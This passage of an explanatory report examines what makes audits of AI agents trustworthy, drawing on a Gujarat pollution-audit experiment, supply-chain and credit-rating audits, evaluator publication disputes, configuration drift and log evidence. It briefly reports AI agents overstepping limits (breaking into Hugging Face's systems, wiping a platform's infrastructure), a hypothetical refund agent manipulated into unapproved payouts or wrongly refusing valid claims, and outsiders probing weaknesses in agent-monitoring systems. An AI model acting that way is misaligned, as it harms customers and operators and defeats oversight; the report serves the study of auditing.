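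- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-checked plants in both groups. The table adds up the researchers' estimates for all pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
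|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Most of the false passes disappeared under the new system. Its auditors therefore reported breaches in about 33% of readings, compared with 15.5% under the old one, even though the re-checks suggest that the plants they audited were, if anything, slightly cleaner.

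The readings for airborne particles show how auditors produced these passes. Ordinary auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor who makes up a number in that range saves the cost of measuring, and the plant passes without a suspiciously low reading.

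Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. Under the new terms, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the result can't be due to more honest firms joining the reformed group. Firms that had filed convenient reports for paying clients became more accurate when clients could no longer choose or pay them and someone checked their work.

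### Whether pollution fell

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. So the reform seems to have made the worst polluters pollute less without bringing many of them into compliance.

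The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit.

An honest audit of an AI agent would need a similar consequence when the agent harms customers, as the shop's agent does when it wrongly refuses small claims.

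### Four changes tested as one

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much any one of them achieved. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If re-checks were the only change, plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the measurements cost would still have a reason to skip them.

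The evidence on the separate parts of the reform is weaker. The pollution levels reported by auditors under the reform jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after engineers had re-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised their work could be checked again.

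Re-checks could also give a government a way to rate evaluators, as Anthropic's policy proposal would require. Disasters are too rare to show which evaluators are careful, but the researchers in Gujarat rated auditors on how well their readings matched a second measurement. Even a modest rate of re-checking makes cheating risky. If a second team re-checks 20% of reports at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding a re-check on all of them.

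A marketplace could try the same system with the refund agents its shops use. It would assign the auditors, pay them from the shops' fees, and have a second auditor recheck one file in five against the payment ledger. In Gujarat, the changes cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The figures also don't show what a similar system for software would cost.

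### Factory audits and credit ratings

Western brands often have auditors check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021, summarising the same study). They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

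Nobody assigned these auditors at random, and no second measurement showed how many violations each factory really had. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and returning auditors may find fewer violations because the factory fixed problems after the first visit. But the findings agree with the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment rules out most of these explanations.

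A buyer's own auditors may do even better. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) studied a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent third-party auditors, which suggests that a third party isn't always stricter. The brand's auditors were second parties, since they worked for the customer, and a customer that gets blamed for conditions at a supplier wants to know about them. By the same reasoning, a marketplace that has to compensate unhappy customers might examine the shop's refund agent more strictly than a certifier would.

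Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews studies of financial, regulatory and factory auditors. It finds that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, could sell the client other services, or face more competition. The finding on competition supports Scholl's view that auditors compete by being lenient, and counts against Fathom's hope for a "race to the top". The finding on other services is relevant to certifiers that also sell insurance or help with repairs. None of the studies concerns AI, but the review's conclusions don't seem to depend on what the client makes.

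The evidence on credit ratings is narrower than its prominence in the debate suggests. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams' assessments of bundled debt within a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

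These comparisons were not randomised either. Still, the two teams in the first study had the same employer, so being separate from the people who need to please clients may matter even within one organisation. This supports the case for internal audit.

### What carries over to AI

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields to find lessons for AI. They divide the design of an audit system into five parts: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, the professional standards that apply, and what must happen after the report.

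The conflicts of interest carry over most directly. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which commissioned an outside audit of the hiring software it sells. HireVue handled the publication of the results, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed. Company control over the report can therefore undermine an outside audit even if the auditor's work is sound.

Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other fields gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a building or inspect the accounts. Outsiders who examined AI products usually had no such right. A few developers now give embedded evaluators deep access, but they do so by agreement and can offer less next time.

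Nearly all of the systems also had specific standards to audit against. In Gujarat, the college engineers could measure the same pollutant, outlet and technology held constant, and compare the result with a legal limit. But two honest auditors of an AI agent may disagree because they chose different files or attacks, as the AgentStripes trial showed. A pay system that penalised every disagreement would penalise an auditor who tried something unusual and found a fault that the re-checker missed.

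Re-checks would work best on claims with a definite answer. Two auditors with the same ledger should agree on how many refunds above $50 went out without approval. For open-ended attacks, the second auditor could repeat the successful ones to confirm they work, and separately try new ones.

Buyers can also compare an audit's price with the cost of doing it properly, a comparison that raised suspicions in Gujarat. If a proper test of a refund agent takes a skilled tester ten days and the supplier paid $2,000 for its audit, the tester probably did much less than ten days' work.

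### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

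Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

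Ten days later, Anthropic set out three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the upper two don't need approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and evaluators can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, started in the lowest.

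A developer's right to approve reports before publication can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a developer commissions 20 reviews and ten are favourable. If it approves all ten favourable reports but only four of the others, readers will see 14 reports, 71% of them favourable. They can't correct for this unless they know how many reviews took place. Developers should at least publish a list of every review they have commissioned, including any whose reports they blocked.

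Redactions do less damage if the reader can see where they are. An auditor of the shop's agent might reasonably leave out the exact wording that tricks it into paying, since customers could copy it. The auditor could still report that customers can get around the approval limit and that the shop loses about $2,400 a week. If the shop removed that sentence, the auditor should be free to say that the shop had removed an important finding.

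OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research, one of the four, says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

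OpenAI also has a lot of influence over the scope. Its first assessment with METR covers one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The blogger objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This seems a more serious limit than the redactions, because an evaluator can publicly object to a deleted paragraph but can't report on a question it never got to investigate.

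Staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the former employees may tell evaluators less.

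### How evaluators hold back

An evaluator can have the right to publish and still choose not to use it fully. METR, which has been unusually open about this, explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good working relationships with companies. This influenced its decision to let companies drop out of the project silently, and made it relatively reluctant to challenge redactions.

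A similar concern affected a report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, on an attack in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The two groups told Reuters they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said some of their decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

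Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft but not unduly influence its conclusions. Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to classify, because an edit can leave a sentence accurate but make it much less alarming. Publishing the company's comments with the report, with confidential details removed, would let readers judge the changes.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still criticize it publicly. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's reviewers had seen five passages missing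 from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions before reaching this view, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic continued to work with METR and later gave it more access. This is encouraging, but one critical review can't show how many other criticisms evaluators have softened. A test like the one in Gujarat could help show this if developers let a second team, which didn't depend on them for future access, examine a random sample of the same evidence.

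### Independence without competence

Independence affects whether an auditor reports a fault, but the auditor has to find it first. Suppose the shop's own staff notice 80% of the refund agent's faults but report only half of those, or 40% of all faults. An outside auditor who notices only 40% of the faults and reports 95% of those would report 38% of all faults. If the outsider had the staff's knowledge of the agent and noticed 80%, they would report 76%. These invented numbers show why an honest outsider may add little without good access and help from the people who run the agent.

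Raji and colleagues describe how a public tester missed a serious fault for years. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure how errors differed between demographic groups. It therefore overlooked that some people of Asian and African American background were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. As a government agency, NIST had little reason to please the software companies, but it began to measure the differences only after outside researchers had published their own audit.

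Skilled outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so insiders given as much dedicated time might have found some of the same weaknesses. The evaluators also had expertise and deep access in both cases, so the results can't be credited to independence alone.

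Even experts have trouble judging what their tests prove. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more when evaluators test a system instead of a model, and still more when they test several agents. "It's a mess," she says. An auditor's independence doesn't reduce this variation, although it may make the auditor more willing to admit it.

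Poorly run tests can also cause harm. In 2026, misconfigured outside tests let models reach real systems that were not part of the exercise. A competent auditor therefore needs to be able to contain a test. Before sending false claims to the shop's agent, the auditor should confirm that the payment tool can't move real money and that the agent can't write to real customers, and should have someone ready to stop the test. A buyer can ask for evidence of all three before signing the contract.

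## How long does a result hold when the agent changes?

Even a competent and honest auditor can only describe the refund agent as it was in the week of the audit. The agent soon changes, partly because of the shop's decisions and partly in ways the shop may never hear about.

### What can change after an audit

| What changes | Example at the shop | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model but keeps its name | The provider, and the shop only if the provider announces it |
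| Instructions | A manager adds "be generous about late deliveries" | The manager |
| Tools | The agent can now split a delayed order into several shipments | The engineers who added the tool |
| Permissions | The agent can open every customer's order history | The administrator |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that one customer never has to send photos | Possibly nobody |
| Connected agents | The delivery agent starts passing on its own refund requests | The delivery agent's owner |
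| Users | A forum publishes a wording that gets false claims paid | The customers who read it |

The shop can record new instructions, tools and permissions because its own staff decide on them. But the agent's memory changes as it works, and customers can start behaving differently without any change to the system. Naik and colleagues list silent changes to a provider's model among the new kinds of failure that agents bring. AgentStripes gives credit for keeping the versions of the model and instructions fixed, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't change unannounced.

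A new tool can invalidate an earlier audit finding. Suppose the shop has fixed its approval rule so that the $50 limit applies to the total for each order, and an auditor has retested it. A month later, the warehouse team gives the agent the tool for splitting delayed orders, which assigns each new shipment its own order number. A customer with a $120 order asks the agent to split it into three, then complains about each shipment. The agent pays $40 three times without approval, because the payment tool treats each shipment as a separate order.

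The policy still requires approval for refunds above $50 per order, the payment tool still enforces it, and the audit report still describes the rule accurately. But the shop can no longer conclude from the report that an employee reviews every purchase on which a customer gets back more than $50. The warehouse team had no obvious reason to consult anyone about refunds, because its tool doesn't move money.

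### The chance that the audited agent is still running

A *material change* is a change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions that is large enough to put an earlier assessment in doubt. If such changes arrive at random, on average every six weeks, the chance that none has happened t weeks after the audit is

P(unchanged) = e^(−t/6).

The table also shows the result for an agent that changes materially only every 26 weeks on average.

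| Time since the audit | Change every 6 weeks | Change every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 51% | 86% |
| 3 months | 11% | 61% |
| 6 months | 1.3% | 37% |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 14% |

Both rates are invented, and a shop can replace them with a count from its own change log. The formula assumes changes are spread randomly over the year. A shop that saves its changes for two large releases a year would keep the audited version running much longer.

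### Which changes matter

Whether a change is material depends on the finding. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting doesn't put any finding in doubt. A new model undermines any finding about how often the agent obeys instructions hidden in a complaint, but it doesn't affect the finding that the payment tool blocks unapproved refunds, because the tool blocks them whichever model is in use. If only one material change in four affects a particular finding, that finding has a 58% chance of lasting three months and an 11% chance of lasting a year.

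To test whether a change is material, the shop needs an exact record of what the auditor examined and a list of what each finding depends on. Quessada-Vial (2026) proposes software for both in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*. The software gives each model, prompt, tool and workflow a version number and uses a fixed *baseline* to record which versions belong together. It then follows the links between components to find what a change could affect. The shop's approval rule depends on order numbers and the new tool creates order numbers, so the software would flag the approval finding for retesting.

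This works only if somebody has recorded that the rule depends on order numbers. Quessada-Vial, who works at the consulting firm PwC, evaluated the proposal with prepared scenarios and three frameworks for building agents, so the evaluation doesn't show how well companies would maintain such records. Quessada-Vial also compared five platforms for managing AI applications. All could track versions of prompts, but none had a built-in fixed baseline or map of dependencies, which the proposal also needs.

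The shop also has to decide who classifies a change. The team that wants to launch a tool shouldn't classify it alone, and if nobody knows what a change could affect, the shop should treat it as material. The shop should compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, because ten small edits to the instructions can add up to a large one. There is no settled rule for any of this. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats three research questions as open: what evidence should justify recertification, who may suspend an approval, and what should happen when an agent gains new tools.

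Regular tests might reveal a silent model update that a change log won't show. The shop could run the same 150 attack cases every week. If an update raised the agent's failure rate on such attacks from zero to 2%, the next run would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, provided the cases were independent.

### An agent that chooses its own path

Even if the shop froze every component, the agent would keep doing things the auditor never saw. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, bases an argument on this, which runs roughly as follows:

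1. An agent chooses its sequence of actions while it runs, and the text it reads can influence the choice.
2. Nobody can therefore list every possible sequence in advance.
3. An overseer's range of responses has to match the range of disturbances it must correct, as in the CASE test for human supervision. This is the *law of requisite variety*, from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby.
4. A one-off audit acts once, while the agent keeps producing new situations.
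5. A one-off audit therefore can't be the only oversight of anything that depends on the path the agent takes.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and Telukunta and colleagues make much the same point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reliable test coverage would cost more than most companies can afford. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which Janssen uses loosely, as an application of Ashby's law rather than a proof. Janssen grades each claim from A to E in an appendix and gives the conclusion a C, meaning defensible but contestable.

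The best objection is that an auditor doesn't need to foresee every path an agent might take if all of them pass through the same control. Every refund goes through the payment tool, so a cap there limits each payment whatever the agent did beforehand. The auditor checks the cap once, and it then applies continuously.

Janssen could accept this, because the audit is then no longer the only form of oversight. But the argument then applies to few supporters of audits, since most also want controls that operate while the agent runs. The argument is stronger against findings about behaviour, such as how often the agent refuses valid claims. Those findings come from a sample of the paths the agent can take, and next month's customers may lead it to take others. A finding about a hard limit should last longer, but only until someone opens a way around the limit, as the warehouse team did.

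### Retesting, re-auditing and letting results lapse

The simplest remedy is to retest at fixed intervals. If material changes arrive every six weeks on average and tests are yearly, the last version tested is in use only about 12% of the time. Testing every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, raises this to 41%, and testing every four weeks raises it to 73%. Because scheduled tests don't depend on anyone noticing a change, they can also catch the effects of memory and of new customer tricks.

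The shop could instead commission a new audit after each material change, which CASE requires for its highest score. A full audit may be too slow for this, because if it takes six weeks, there is a 63% chance that the agent will change materially again before the audit ends. Retesting only the findings that the change could affect makes more sense. For the order-splitting tool, that would mean an afternoon of test claims.

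Under Naik and colleagues' AgentStripes, a result lapses with the agent's next release, which avoids arguments over which changes matter. Ratings based on actual runs also lapse if they depend on a model service that has changed. Anyone who wants to reuse a result more than twelve months old has to reassess the agent first.

A supplier can't argue for an exception to this rule, but a release that only corrects a spelling mistake voids the result just as a new payment tool would. A supplier that releases a new version every week would never keep a result for longer than a week, and might delay a security fix to keep its level. The rule also doesn't cover changes the shop makes outside the release, such as raising the payment limit in its own settings.

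The most practical approach for the shop is probably to retest the affected findings after each recorded change and run a broader test every few months to cover unrecorded changes. An outside buyer who can't see the change log is safer with the lapse rule.

### Evidence from the running agent

The shop could also collect evidence continuously from its logs. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that such monitoring is necessary once systems adapt in use, but that it does not replace other testing. Most of the monitoring research it covers provides individual safeguards without connecting them to the requirements and records an auditor would need.

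Janssen argues that even a log of every action can't settle an auditor's question of fact unless it identifies what kind of event took place and how the events relate to each other. For example, if one purchase is refunded under three new order numbers, the auditor can tell whether the customer got back more than $50 only if the log links those numbers to the original order. Without that link, the entries look like three ordinary refunds, and recording more detail about each one won't help. Janssen has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which three groups of experts would try to answer the same questions from progressively richer records.

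Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, calls the underlying mistake the *container fallacy*: assuming that evidence is sufficient because a log or similar record exists. The model has five levels:

1. **Ad hoc.** Staff assemble evidence by hand when someone challenges a decision, which takes days or weeks.
2. **Process-attested.** The operator has documented its procedures, but staff still need hours or days to reconstruct a decision.
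3. **Property-instrumented.** The system records the required facts by design, and software reconstructs the decision in minutes or hours.
4. **Sufficiency-tested.** The operator has checked whether its records can answer a set of likely questions.
5. **Continuously attested.** The operator monitors whether the records still suffice as the system changes, and an alarm alerts staff when they don't.

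An operator gets a separate level for each kind of fact, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Its overall level is the lowest of its levels for the facts needed to answer outsiders' questions. If adding the order-splitting tool leaves a level 5 shop unable to trace refunds to the original purchase, the shop should notice soon afterwards, provided its set of questions includes one about tracing refunds.

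Solozobov tried the method on 140 synthetic scenarios. On average, the records were 100% complete for conventional software, 85% for a single agent on one platform, and 53.6% for several agents working across different systems. Solozobov wrote both the scenarios and the rules that scored them, and presents the results as a demonstration that the method can run. The results don't show how complete the records of real agents are.

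The trial also scored public reports of three real incidents, including one in February 2026 in which a coding agent wiped out the infrastructure of an online course platform. Each report scored 57.1%. Of seven kinds of fact, two were complete, two earned half credit and two were missing. The missing facts were the limits on the agent's actions and the policy in force. The seventh kind, the model's reasoning, was hidden but got full credit because the method accepts a record of what the model was allowed to do as a substitute. That credit seems undeserved, since the reports didn't give the limits on the agent's actions. Without it, each report would score 3/7, or about 43%. Because the policy was missing, readers also couldn't tell what rules, if any, allowed the agent to do such damage.

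### What an outsider can verify

The operator usually produces and stores this evidence, and could change it before an auditor arrives. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence according to which parties an outsider could catch tampering with it.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Ordinary logs kept by the provider | Changes by the agent |
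| 2 | Signed records, with fingerprints held by an outside witness | Also later changes by the operator or provider |
| 3 | Records produced in a protected computing environment that can prove which code ran | Also records that the provider invented from the start |

To reach grade 2, the shop's software could sign each record and regularly send an outside body a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the log's contents. If someone at the shop later deletes the record of an embarrassing refund, the log will no longer match the fingerprint. The outside body never needs to see customers' data. But this method can't detect a refund that was already missing from the log when the software computed the fingerprint.

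Grade 3 would let an outsider confirm that the agent is still running the code and configuration the auditor examined. Buyers could then check whether an audit still applies instead of estimating it from an average rate of change. But Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that the check proves only which code and configuration ran, not whether the agent behaved correctly.

The grades don't measure how much the records cover either. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. In 74 of them, the reading had stopped at exactly the maximum size the software could handle. A fingerprint of a cut-off file is still valid, so they want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

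Outsiders still cannot check some facts about an agent. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype auditor for agents hosted on another company's platform. The prototype couldn't confirm some properties without platform access, administrator rights or evidence from the agent's owner. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts related to agents. Action records and tool controls were much easier to inspect than the location of checkpoints, the independence of checkers or the ways users could challenge a decision. Operators may have such controls without publishing them.

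An outsider can also gather evidence that the shop doesn't control. A marketplace whose contract allows it could place a $120 order, ask the agent to split it and complain about each shipment. Any refunds would appear in the marketplace's bank account. With the shop's permission, an auditor could get a statement directly from the shop's payment processor and look for refunds missing from the shop's log. The statement wouldn't show whether an employee had approved the refunds, so the auditor would still depend on the shop's records for that.

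## Do audits lead to repairs and fewer incidents?

Even an accurate, up-to-date audit report reduces the refund agent's losses from split claims only if someone at the shop repairs the payment rule and the repair works. No published study seems to have followed deployed AI agents from audit to repair to a change in losses. The evidence on agents consists of simulations, a benchmark and a small trial of an audit method. Studies of earlier AI products and other industries provide stronger evidence, but only some of their findings are likely to apply to agents.

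### Simulated companies

In *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, Acharya (2026) ran a computer simulation of companies 750 times across five business scenarios and five maturity levels. Simulated companies at the top two levels had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at the lowest level and completed 32.6% more of their tasks effectively.

Acharya also reports that the differences between levels were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. Random variation between runs is therefore very unlikely to explain them, but this doesn't show that real companies at those levels would differ in the same way. If a program assumes that governance prevents failures, anyone can make the p-value as small as they like by running it more times.

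Telukunta and colleagues point out that such maturity models record whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. The shop's faulty approval limit could therefore count towards a high maturity level, as it could under CAGE-1.

A second simulation makes it easier to see where such results come from, because its assumptions are public. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, invented three hospitals that start with 4, 10 and 22 agents and add more over six months. Each month, every agent has a base chance of 8% of drifting outside its approved role, 6% of nearly exposing patient data and 4% of facing an attack through hidden instructions, among other risks. The hospitals operate under four conditions.

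| Condition | Share of failures detected, by assumption |
|---|---|
| No governance | None |
| A register of agents only | 85% of duplicate agents, 70% of agents without an owner, little else |
| Generic AI risk management | 25% to 50% |
| The full framework | 78% to 92% |

The full framework reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. In the medium-sized hospital, it led to 0.12 incidents per agent per month, compared with 0.24 under generic risk management. (The paper gives this difference as 56%, but the two rates imply about 50%.)

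Most of this result follows from the table. Prakash and colleagues assumed that the framework works at 50% of its full strength in the first month and 97% in the sixth, with an average of about 78%. Multiplying that average by the assumed detection rates gives 61% to 72%. The simulation produced detection rates of 62% to 74%, so its 12,000 runs added little to this simple calculation.

The robustness checks have the same weakness. When Prakash and colleagues made failures 50% more common and doubled the growth in agents, the framework still reduced incidents by 56%. But a control that stops a fixed share of failures will stop roughly the same share however many there are. A more demanding check would lower the framework's detection rates substantially.

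Prakash and colleagues did vary how fast hospitals adopt the framework. If adoption stalled at about three quarters of full strength, the incident rate was 0.186 per agent per month instead of 0.111. They say that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but their figures suggest it erases a little under half, because a 60% reduction to 0.111 implies a rate of about 0.28 without governance.

In the small and medium-sized hospitals without governance, a rise in the share of agents without an owner tended to precede a rise in incidents, but in the large hospital the correlation was negative, at about −0.5. This difference was harder to predict from the assumptions. Prakash and colleagues suspect that incident rates in the large hospital had levelled off while other problems kept growing. If real hospitals behaved this way, an auditor who applied one warning threshold to all of them would sometimes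 flag the wrong ones.

Neither simulation can show that governance works, because the size of the effect depends on the author's assumptions. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that no data exist from hospitals that use their framework, and they call their results projections. Their simulation also includes no auditors. It compares hospitals that have controls with hospitals that don't, so even a perfectly realistic version wouldn't show that an audit makes a hospital install a control or repair a faulty one.

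### Rules given to working models

A benchmark gives more direct evidence because it tests real models. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) compared agents with and without a governance procedure on 75 healthcare tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, in simulated hospital and insurance software. The procedure, about 5,200 characters placed before each task, set out a sequence of work and nine kinds of decision that the agent must leave to people.

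With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at 10 of 25 insurance requests, compared with 6 without it. The procedure did not reliably help weaker models. Successes rose from 2 to 4 out of 20 when a single added sentence told the agent to re-read everything it had written to the records and check that it had been saved. With samples this small, any of these differences could be chance.

Some agents did worse with the procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on the tasks of an insurance company's reviewer fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Johnson and Naimi also tried replacing the general procedure with a specific description of what a finished case should contain. With that description, Opus 4.8 succeeded at 17 of the 25 insurance requests on a single attempt, but its successes at managing patients' care fell to 10, from 14 under the general procedure.

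The benchmark is relevant to repairs, although nobody audited its agents and it measured completed tasks rather than harm. After an audit, the shop may be tempted to add a page of rules to the agent's instructions, because this is quick and gives the auditor a document to review. The benchmark results suggest that such a repair can have no effect or can damage work that was fine before, which is another reason to include valid claims in the retest.

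### An audit method at two organisations

Kim and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, tried their assurance framework at two organisations. The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, from the leaders who wanted it to the staff who use it, and tries to include the people it affects. Interviews cover every stage from the original idea to monitoring after launch. The assessor then collects data, code and documents, and rates the process and outcome of each stage separately on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor recommends improvements in a report, and at the next visit checks whether the organisation made them and, if not, what prevented it.

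That second visit would have provided the missing evidence on repairs, but both trials ended before it. One trial concerned a tool that labelled business documents for a large company, and the other a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Kim and colleagues don't describe either tool as an agent.

They interviewed four people about the document tool and found that the company had gone ahead with it, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible, because it wanted to show it was doing something with AI. The tool's designer said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". This serious finding could not lead to a repair because the company had already shut the tool down. Seven people discussed the housing tool, which was still in testing. One staff member who used it wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no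 way to find out.

These examples show that the method can uncover problems, at least when its designers carry it out, but not that anyone fixed those problems. Kim and colleagues didn't collect data on how well either tool performed, so they couldn't have detected an improvement.

Six experts then watched a ten-minute presentation of the framework and gave their opinions. They generally expected it to be useful. But one, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and its systems better. The experts' expectations are weak evidence of an effect, particularly because several of them work in the field that the framework would expand.

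Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They think a true test would assign organisations at random, help them implement the recommendations, and follow them for several years. Few competing methods have stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about two thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

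### What changed after earlier AI audits

Some earlier audits led to repairs that outsiders could measure. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) later retested the same companies' products with the same photographs and added two companies that the first study had not named.

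| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors at the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not included | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not included | 22.5% |

All three named companies released substantially improved versions within months. The two unnamed companies still had error rates similar to the named companies' original rates. This suggests that publicity, and not just general progress in the technology, contributed to the improvements.

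The comparison is limited because the named companies weren't a random sample. Amazon and Kairos weren't in the first test, so it's impossible to say whether they had improved too. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so their products may have improved less on other faces. The retest measured errors but couldn't show whether fewer people suffered from a wrong result, which also depends on who uses the software and for what. Police forces and other buyers may also be more likely to buy a more accurate product.

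Only some AI audits have led to the kind of accountability they were meant to bring about. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultants. The review counted any documented consequence, including product changes, fines and even news coverage of a neglected problem.

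In some large successes, the repair was to stop using the dataset or algorithm. The creators of *80 Million Tiny Images*, a collection of pictures used to train AI models, withdrew it after an audit of its contents. Microsoft discontinued a collection of celebrities' faces after an investigation by the *Financial Times*. Birhane and colleagues also credit Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, with helping to overturn an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and to end the use of one that sorted visa applications.

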